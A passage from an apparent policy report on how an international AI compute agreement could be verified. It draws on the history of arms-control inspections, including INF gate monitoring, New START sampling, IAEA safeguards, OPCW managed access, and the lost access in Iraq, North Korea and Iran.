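Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Better analysis tools would help each side find undeclared runs, but would also help it extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when the other side handed it over. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, hiring records and publications, even very limited reports could reveal a development schedule. The other side can also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools.

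Daley expects a feedback loop in which a state that fears such inferences hands over less data, leaving the other side less certain of its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. Technical analysis alone cannot settle how much uncertainty is acceptable, as the United States and the Soviet Union found in their 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections.

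In Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis means that each visit or record reveals more about both compliance and everything else. This lowers the minimum access that the verifier needs, but also the maximum that the prover can safely allow. Agreement becomes harder only if the maximum falls further than the minimum. Daley does not measure either effect, so his argument shows that progress in monitoring can make agreement harder, but not how likely this is.

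In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) argues that monitoring tools that work without the other side's consent make agreements more likely, because the treaty then exposes nothing new. A state loses little by declaring a data centre that satellites have already found. Better concealment makes agreements less likely, because the verifier needs more intrusive access to be equally confident.

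### Trade secrets and customer data

Companies have their own reasons to keep inspectors out. To check the size of a training run, an inspector might ask which chips a developer has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what work they are doing. Daley warns that the answers could reveal how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process. A cloud data centre also handles other people's data, and its inference records may include questions from customers, who had no part in the agreement.

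In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They accepted the inspections partly because proving that West Germany was not building a bomb would give Moscow less reason to attack. A company that opens its data centre to inspectors gets no comparable benefit, unless inspection is a condition of doing business or helps it win customers.

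Panda separates IAEA checks on civilian activity within a country from checks that rival states make on each other's weapons. Commercial secrets are likely to matter more in civilian checks and military secrets in weapons checks, though an AI data centre may contain both. Harack and colleagues think that methods good enough to reassure armed forces and intelligence agencies could probably also protect most commercial and personal information. That seems reasonable for technical leaks, but these methods would not help a company that mainly feared what its own government might do with an inspector's findings.

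### What the remedies leave unsolved

One remedy is to limit what inspectors see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided the proposal endangered their own secrets, including stealth technology. A later proposal confined intrusive inspections of missile production to one facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but the risk was small enough for both sides to sign the treaty in 1987.

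Such limits protect secrets near the evidence, but they do not help when the evidence itself is secret. Vaynman calls the trade-off "immutable" in such cases and gives the example of a list of military bases, which an enemy could use to choose targets. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to be similarly protective of the locations of their chips. They describe special hardware that would permit strict monitoring while hiding its exact location, although a verifier could not easily inspect chips without warning if it did not know where they were.

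The inspected party also has to believe that the limits work. An independent inspectorate could disclose only whether a state had complied, but Iraq's experience shows why a state might not trust it to do so. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed, a property he calls "filterability". He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could be protected against a hostile state.

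Privacy-preserving computation could keep much of the sensitive information away from human inspectors. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware and software both sides have examined. It would run agreed checks on confidential records and release only the agreed results. A zero-knowledge proof similarly lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing why. These methods are especially promising for model designs and customer data. But the results would be wrong if the records were false, so Harack and colleagues would also install simple verification hardware in the data centres being monitored. Installing it would require physical access, and full-scale use would take at least a year of preparation, perhaps several.

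The parties can also agree to verify a narrower claim. According to Harack and colleagues, a method that revealed nothing except compliance might avoid the trade-off entirely. A statement that no run on a particular cluster exceeded the limit reveals much less than the cluster's full records, although a long series of such statements could still reveal a pattern.

The narrow claim does not cover other clusters. To show that no forbidden run took place anywhere in the country, the prover would have to extend compute accounting to all its chips. The accounts would be incomplete if the country made chips in secret, and looking for secret factories may require the broad access that the narrow claim was meant to avoid.

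## Treaty inspectorates that had access

For decades, governments have let foreign inspectors into missile plants, nuclear facilities and chemical works, although all of these hold secrets. They have mostly done so by limiting what the inspectors could reach, depending on what the inspectors had to find.

### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, it was the first agreement to introduce extensive verification, including on-site inspections.

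A missile factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and both left the factory in closed canisters, so a satellite could not tell them apart. Under the treaty, inspectors worked outside the gate instead of on the assembly line so that the SS-25's design would stay secret.

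Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk and checked the vehicles that left it. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made parts for a banned American missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a banned missile. At Votkinsk, they could measure the larger loads, X-ray the section of a canister where the two missiles differed, and have eight canisters a year opened, but they could not see the rest of the factory's work.

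This was an enclosure, and it worked because missiles are large. A similar gate would probably detect a lorry full of server racks, but not a copied file of model weights.

The treaty had settled the right of access, but the two sides still had to work out the details. The first Soviet team, 22 men under Colonel Anatoly Samarin, reached Utah on 2 July 1988. The American commander at Votkinsk met often with Soviet officials in his first weeks to discuss construction schedules, monitoring equipment and whether each country was treating the other's inspectors equally well, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Harder questions went to a joint commission in Geneva. The Federation reports that gate monitoring was one of the commission's main topics for 18 months.

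Other inspectors checked the declarations. In 1988 American teams made 114 visits covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams made 31. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides' teams recorded a total of 7,681 declared items. Inspectors then watched the two sides destroy 2,692 missiles, the last in May 1991. After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, then 15, then 10, until the inspections ended in 2001.

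The arrangement continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), a research project's website, reproduces official American answers stating that six of the successor states had sites open to inspection. Four of them divided the visits to American sites among themselves.

In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it owned SS-23s, a type of missile that the Soviet Union had promised to destroy under the INF Treaty. American inspectors had been in East Germany two years earlier, but only at declared Soviet sites. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that the treaty bound only the two superpowers, so inspectors did not verify the destruction of missiles that the superpowers' allies owned. The superpowers also needed consent for inspections from the countries where they had stationed their own missiles. Two states with an AI agreement would need the same kind of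 consent if they kept chips in data centres abroad.

The treaty eventually collapsed over a different weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts that the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and gave notice of withdrawal in 2019, citing the violation. By then there had been no inspections for more than a decade, so the dispute is little evidence of how well they had worked. It is also impossible to know whether Votkinsk would have shipped any SS-20s without monitoring, because the Soviet Union had just agreed to scrap them and might have kept its word anyway.

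### Picking one missile

START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that was in force from 1994 to 2009, kept American monitors at Votkinsk and added about a dozen kinds of visit. Its successor, New START, dropped the gate monitoring. Each side had 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places that held only undeployed ones. The visiting side had to give at least 32 hours' notice before its team landed, but named the site only after the team arrived.

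At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile. A crew exposed the missile's front section, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts said an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check this with a radiation detector.

Although each visit sampled only one missile, the visits were a good check against large-scale cheating, which was what mattered for the balance between two arsenals of this size. By the sampling formula, if a tenth of the missiles had carried more warheads than declared, ten visits would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, and thirty visits, or three years' worth, a 96 per cent chance. If only one missile in a hundred had been wrong, ten visits would have had a less than 10 per cent chance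 of finding it.

The United States and Russia made 328 inspection visits, by the US State Department's count, before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the visits never resumed. Inspectors checked the data that the two countries continuously exchanged. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each side notified the other when one moved or changed status. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm whether the United States had permanently converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers, even after its inspectors had looked at them.

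### Accounting for nuclear material

Missile inspectors counted large objects, but nuclear inspectors often have to account for material in the form of powders, liquids and gases. Civilian use of this material is legal, and the IAEA has to establish that none of it has gone missing.

IAEA safeguards use two thresholds. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (IAEA 2024). This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A timeliness goal is the period within which inspectors should detect the loss of one significant quantity. It is one month for highly enriched uranium (IAEA 2025) and a year for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel, which a state would have to enrich further before it could make a bomb.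 Few rules outside the nuclear field define so exactly how large a violation matters and how quickly inspectors should detect it.

Each facility keeps accounts, and at the end of a period the operator measures what is left:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 40, ships 35 and finishes with 103, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The material may be stuck in pipes, the scales may be slightly wrong, or someone may have taken it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material themselves to check the operator's figures, and statisticians judge whether the missing amount is larger than normal errors would produce.

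At a large plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the normal error can be as much as 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The accounts alone could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb. AI chips are easier to account for because they are separate items, like the fuel assemblies in a reactor, and an inspector who can see all of them can count them exactly.

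### Seals, cameras and design checks

Cameras and seals partly make up for the weakness of the accounts, because inspectors don't have to remeasure the contents of an undisturbed container. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) calls this one of the most important parts of the agency's verification work.

The equipment is gradually changing. Inspectors used to send many seals back to headquarters, but they can check a newer kind on site. At five facilities in four countries, a laser curtain monitors a whole storage area and detects anyone who enters, so it can replace a separate seal on every container. Software now helps inspectors review camera footage at seven Canadian facilities. In 2024 the IAEA approved the routine use of remote data from reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

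Such instruments can keep monitoring a site when inspectors cannot visit. The IAEA credits them with maintaining continuity of knowledge at sites in Ukraine that inspectors had trouble reaching during the war. It also reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other field systems were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time. That figure measures reliability, not how often a skilled opponent could defeat them.

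Inspectors also check the building against the plans that a state has submitted. This process, called design information verification, is meant to confirm that the plans are correct and complete and that nobody has misused the facility, as NTI explains. It is easier during construction, and IAEA inspectors have already been visiting a fuel plant in Japan whose main building is not due for completion until March 2028. Similarly, an inspector could most easily look for hidden cables or rooms in a data centre while it was being built.

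Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported the IAEA's most recent figures, which come from a video the agency showed at a symposium in November 2026. The IAEA's own summary for 2023 is more detailed.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
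| Surveillance cameras | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Samples collected | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |

In 2023 the IAEA's safeguards work covered 1,367 facilities and other locations, and 165 facilities sent it data remotely. Staff spent 14,302 days in the field, including travel and rest. The safeguards department had 848 staff, of whom about 275 were in the core group of inspectors, according to a 2022 IAEA bulletin. The department spent €162 million from its regular budget, plus €28 million in extra contributions. That comes to about €61,000 for each verification, although the money also paid for laboratories, analysts and other things. By June 2025 the department had some 55,600 pieces of equipment in use, which had cost more than €259 million.

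### Looking for what nobody declared

For a long time the IAEA concentrated on material that states had declared. Under a standard safeguards agreement, routine inspectors go to agreed points within declared facilities, usually with a day to a week's notice. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared one, and governments negotiated an Additional Protocol to widen the IAEA's access.

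A state that accepts the protocol must report more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment, and admit inspectors to more places. The IAEA calls these extra visits complementary access. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or only two if inspectors already at the site want to see another building there. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and send them to a laboratory, where a few particles may show that someone once handled enriched uranium.

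This wider access made up about 6 per cent of verifications in 2018 (183 complementary accesses out of 3,011), according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Much of the search for undeclared activity takes place at headquarters, where analysts compare declarations with satellite images, trade records and publications.

To decide where to look, the analysts list every plausible way a state could obtain a significant quantity. It might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant or build a secret one. They estimate how long each route would take and give more attention to the shorter ones, especially those that would take two years or less. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied its current version of this method to 45 states. The method suits the problem Baker and colleagues identified for AI, where a rational cheater would use whichever route the verifier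 checks least well.

The IAEA's conclusions show that it is much harder to establish that a state's declaration is complete than that it is correct. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. In 61 other states with the Additional Protocol in force, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. A later statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, puts the number still under evaluation at 63. Many of these states have little nuclear industry and are not suspected of anything, but the IAEA will not conclude that a state has no undeclared material without a long evaluation. An AI inspectorate could probably confirm a country's declared chip count years before it could say with confidence that the country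 had no other chips.

### Chemical weapons and ordinary factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had to watch governments destroy their existing weapons and still has to check that the chemical industry is not making new ones.

To verify the destruction of chemical weapons, inspectors lived at or near the destruction plants and worked in shifts for as long as the plants ran. They counted the munitions or weighed the containers as they arrived, confirmed the contents with samples, followed them through the process by camera and instrument readings, and checked that nothing usable came out. States destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents in this way, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Inspectors could be very sure that these weapons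 were destroyed because they monitored them from arrival to destruction, but they could not tell from their work at the plants whether a state had left other weapons undeclared.

Industry inspections cover far more sites, but much more thinly. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely civilians use them. It also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because they might be able to switch to making weapons. Governments declare past and expected activity. The UK government reported on 2024 in March 2025, and in August and September it declared what its scheduled-chemical sites expected to do in 2026. Inspectors can therefore compare a plant's activity with its forecast as well as its history.

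The OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 in both 2024 and 2025. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so 200 inspections a year means an average of one visit per site every 25 years, although inspectors visit the more dangerous plants much more often. An annual chance of 4 per cent would be below the 9.1 per cent needed for deterrence in the earlier example, even if every visit to a violator led to detection and punishment. For ordinary plants, the system probably depends on declarations, export controls and the legal risk to employees as much as on inspectors.

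Notice periods vary widely across the three systems:

| Visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| INF short-notice inspection | 16 hours before arrival in the country |
| New START inspection | 32 hours before arrival in the country |
| IAEA complementary access | 24 hours, or 2 if inspectors are already at the site |
| Chemical plant using Schedule 2 chemicals | 48 hours |
| Chemical plant using Schedule 3 or other organic chemicals | 120 hours |
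| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours before arrival in the country |

A five-day delay before inspectors get access is acceptable at a chemical plant if the evidence is in the design of its pipes and reactors, which the operator cannot easily rebuild in that time. Similarly, a company would struggle to remove thousands of AI chips in a day or two without anyone noticing. But it could stop a forbidden training run in seconds, so inspectors checking a rule about what the chips compute need either records that the operator cannot alter or instruments that are already installed.

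### How a managed visit runs

The convention's most detailed rules on managed access are for challenge inspections. No state has requested one, but governments and the OPCW have practised the procedure in mock inspections. The suspected state first receives notice of the visit and a description of the area the inspectors want to enter. It may propose a different boundary. Negotiating the boundary and travelling to the site can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country.

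The delay would defeat the inspection if the operator could drive the evidence away. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must therefore start recording vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors may take over monitoring the exits when they reach it. They can examine departing vehicles, but not private cars or people on foot. That exception is reasonable for tonnes of chemicals, but not for model weights, which a person could carry out on a small drive.

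Once the team arrives at the site, its hosts spend up to three hours explaining the layout, the safety rules and which areas they consider sensitive. The inspectors present a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to particular rooms. The hosts may remove papers from desks, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. They may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a listed substance, so that the inspectors don't learn the recipe of a commercial product. If there are many similar rooms, the hosts may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number at random. In exceptional cases only one inspector may enter.

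A host government that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. It might open part of a covered machine or show delivery records. The visit lasts no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The inspectors' report describes what they found and how much access and cooperation they received, so the other governments can take any obstruction into account.

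Routine industry visits are calmer and usually shorter. The inspectors have a briefing, tour the plant, look at records and sometimes take samples, which they normally analyse on site. Their instruments can compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches.

Most of these protections would work as well in a data centre as in a factory. The exceptions are covering the electronics and logging off the computers, because computers hold most of the evidence in a data centre but are usually incidental to what inspectors want to know in a chemical plant. Under such rules, inspectors could still count chips and trace cables, but to learn what the chips had been doing, they would need something like the privacy-preserving checks that Harack and colleagues propose.

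Industry inspections, like any check of declared sites, cannot rule out a secret workshop or a hidden stock of old weapons. In October 2025, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks worldwide.

### Patterns across 33 treaties

These three systems are the best known, but they may not be typical. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University post, June 2026) uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It distinguishes inspectors sent by the parties themselves from those of an institution, either an existing organisation or one the treaty created.

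The parties to bilateral treaties nearly always inspect each other. They supplied the inspectors 95 per cent of the time, and an institution did so 4.9 per cent of the time. In multilateral treaties, an institution supplied the inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to organise, and a violator finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The comparison rests on small numbers, though. The full set contains 99 mechanisms, so the 4.9 per cent can represent at most four bilateral ones.

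Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. Examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the 337-facility network that detects nuclear tests. Part of the difference may come from the work institutions do, rather than from greater skill at running sensors. Cameras make more sense for a permanent body that watches the same stores of nuclear material for decades than for a team that comes to count warheads for a day. At Votkinsk, two rivals kept up continuous monitoring for years without a neutral institution.

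By contrast, all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with satellites and other national technical means are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment. Most states lack these capabilities, so a multilateral treaty that relied on them would leave many members dependent on what a few powers chose to share.

The database contains only concluded agreements, so if Coe and Vaynman are right about secrecy, it omits the rivals with the most to fear from inspectors, who never signed anything. Access has worked well for governments that were willing to grant it, but their experience is a poor guide to how many others could be persuaded. This selection also makes a clean record hard to interpret, because governments that intend to keep a rule have less reason to fear inspections. Thousands of visits without a violation could mean that the inspectors deterred cheating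 or that few of the governments they visited wanted to cheat.

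## Cases in which access was missing, refused or lost

Governments have also made rules that nobody could check by inspection, or that inspectors could check only until the host government sent them away. The important questions in each case are what outsiders could and could not learn from a distance, what happened to the rule, and what besides access might explain the outcome.

### Three inspections or seven

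In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive dust that other countries can collect, but they may detect only a tremor from an underground test. Daley recounts that seismologists could not always tell such a tremor from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, while the United States was asking for seven.

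Neither number, three or seven, came from a technical calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a test. Three inspections at random would have a 6 per cent chance of reaching the right place, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Analysts who could pick out the most suspicious tremors would do much better.

The treaty signed later that year covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspection. Both superpowers moved their testing underground and continued it for decades. The lack of access did not cause violations, because the negotiators narrowed the rule to what they could check from outside. Even a compromise on five visits might not have been enough to secure a ban on underground tests, because the two sides also disagreed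 about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and weapons designers in both countries wanted to keep testing.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. They did not see the other buildings there, or the secret plants at other sites, where Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Foreign intelligence agencies did little better. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's later survey of the bombing. Inspectors eventually identified more than twenty nuclear sites.

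Iraq also planned to exploit the time between visits. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to make a bomb from the enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel only at their next visit, which could have been months later. The war stopped the work before Iraq could finish a bomb.

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA could have asked for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site in Iraq, but it never did. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers kept a team out of a site near Falluja and fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed lorries driving away with enrichment equipment. The new rights clearly mattered, but the inspectors also had tips from intelligence agencies and a defector, and the Security Council was keeping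 sanctions in place until Iraq disarmed, so it is difficult to say how much they would have found with the rights alone.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away, visited hundreds of sites and supervised the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The IAEA also found that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. On 7 March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, wanted several more months, but the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Their own search found no stockpiles of such weapons.

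Inspectors with access had therefore corrected the errors of outside intelligence, but they had not convinced the governments that were ready to act. Iraq's earlier obstruction and Washington's long-standing wish to remove Saddam Hussein help explain why.

### North Korea

North Korea accepted IAEA inspections in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at one time. Inspectors took samples, and the age of the plutonium in them indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that looked like nuclear waste stores, and the waste might have revealed how much plutonium the country had made. The IAEA requested a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which barred it from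 making nuclear weapons.

Inspectors lost another source of evidence in 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting them record each rod's position. Measuring particular rods could have helped establish the reactor's history, but this was no longer possible once the rods were mixed up.

In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze with cameras and seals for eight years, and the plants stayed shut. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea removed the seals, expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and extracted plutonium from the stored spent fuel rods. It tested its first nuclear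 device in October 2006.

Outsiders could detect the tests and see the reactor's steam, but enrichment was easier to hide. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed visiting American scientists a hall in a building at Yongbyon and said it held 2,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Satellites had been photographing the building all along, and inspectors had known it as a fuel factory until their final expulsion in 2009.

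North Korea had probably separated undeclared plutonium before inspectors first arrived, and it expelled them once it had decided to resume production, so their departure alone does not explain why it built a bomb. Because of the seals and cameras, other governments knew almost immediately that the freeze was over. They had years to respond before the first test, but could not agree on a response that stopped it.

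### A ban without an inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence soon suspected the laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not settle the matter from abroad. Foreign scientists could not investigate in the city until after President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

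Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit one another's facilities. They made several visits to civilian sites but never agreed on terms for visiting military ones, and the arrangement lapsed.

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would provide for declarations and on-site visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Both objections may have been correct, and other governments also had doubts, but the American decision ended the negotiations.

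The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group in Geneva that the convention has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also credited the treaty with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. That is possible, because a ban can influence governments that never meant to cheat, and many armies consider biological weapons unreliable anyway. Without inspections, it is very hard to tell how many members have complied.

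### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

Iran is the best-documented recent case. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers and the European Union, it accepted limits on enrichment and unusually close monitoring. The United States left the agreement in May 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts that Iran then exceeded the limits and, in February 2021, ended the extra monitoring. It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol and giving the IAEA early notice of new plants. Inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared enrichment plants but no longer enter the workshops that made centrifuges.

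On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, because for years it had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several locations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States also bombed Iran on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

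Inspectors temporarily regained some access in Iran. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility except a power station in the early stages of construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not visited any of the bombed ones. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February, and since then the IAEA has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

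The most recent figures for Iran's enriched uranium therefore date from 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the total at 9,874.9 kilograms, of which 9,040.5 were in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. The last column of this table multiplies each amount by its highest possible enrichment:

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium as hexafluoride | Uranium-235 in it, at most |
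|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

The 60 per cent material is the most worrying because it is close to weapons grade. It could contain more than ten significant quantities of 25 kilograms each, which agrees with the figure of ten weapons in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, and the remaining 8 were an estimate.

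Since then the IAEA has had a starting figure for Iran's uranium but no later figure to compare it with. Iran has not reported what happened to the material, and inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge, so they cannot assume that it is where they last saw it. The IAEA's timeliness goal is to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check the material for 17 months. It has not found that Iran diverted any uranium, but it cannot rule out diversion.

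Inspectors could probably rebuild part of the account if Iran cooperated. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, describes how in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025). The agency has records from shortly before the strikes, including a count of tagged storage cylinders. The 60 per cent material would fit into 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. If all the cylinders were found intact, inspectors could weigh them, sample the contents and compare the results with the records.

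Such small containers are easy to move, however, and as the bombing began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken unspecified "special measures" to protect its material. The bombs may also have buried or dispersed some of it. If Iran reported that it had lost a tenth of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent in the rubble, the missing 44 kilograms would contain up to 26 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. Inspectors might sift contaminated debris for years without being able to show whether the uranium was there or in a tunnel elsewhere.

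The gap in the centrifuge record is worse. Inspectors knew of more than 20,000 machines at the declared plants before the strikes, but they don't know how many others Iran has made since February 2021. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) quotes the IAEA as wanting the uranium gap addressed urgently but writing that it "will not be able to restore" its knowledge of centrifuge production. Even if inspectors counted every machine they could find, they would not know how many there should be. The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025) reported that diplomats expected a new deal to start with a fresh baseline, even though inspectors could not fill all the gaps. An AI inspectorate that recounted the chips after a break in monitoring could have a similar permanent gap in its record of how they were used.

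Satellite images showed vehicles regularly driving up to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran kept much of its most enriched uranium, but the IAEA could not confirm what the vehicles were doing there. Outside analysts expected the new enrichment plant to be inside those tunnels, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA wrote in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

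Iran says that it cannot discuss inspections while the United States is threatening to attack it again. The IAEA replied to an earlier version of this argument that a state cannot make its safeguards obligations conditional on the removal of threats. Iran has also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and it wants guarantees of confidentiality, the Associated Press reports. Iran may be using the threat of attack as an excuse, but it has been bombed twice and has an obvious reason not to reveal where its remaining uranium is. The safeguards agreement remains in force, but the IAEA can no longer carry it out at most of the sites that matter.

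### New START without its inspectors

After New START inspections stopped in March 2020, the United States and Russia kept exchanging data and notifications for almost three years. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, complaining that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the data exchanges stopped. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits.

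The United States could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile. The State Department could not confirm Russia's compliance with the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It judged that Russia was probably close to the limit in 2024 and may have gone slightly over it for part of the year. Inspections might have narrowed any dispute to individual missiles, but without them the two sides could rule out only a large build-up.

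The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, mainly because it allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, and because the war in Ukraine had made a new agreement much harder to negotiate. Lost access was not the main cause. Both sides had spare warheads that they could have loaded onto existing missiles, yet the limits seem to have held fairly well for the three years after the suspension. A rule can apparently hold for some time without inspectors if breaking it offers little advantage. Russia and the United States also had years of earlier inspection data, which the parties to a first AI agreement would not have.

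### Why nobody requests a challenge inspection

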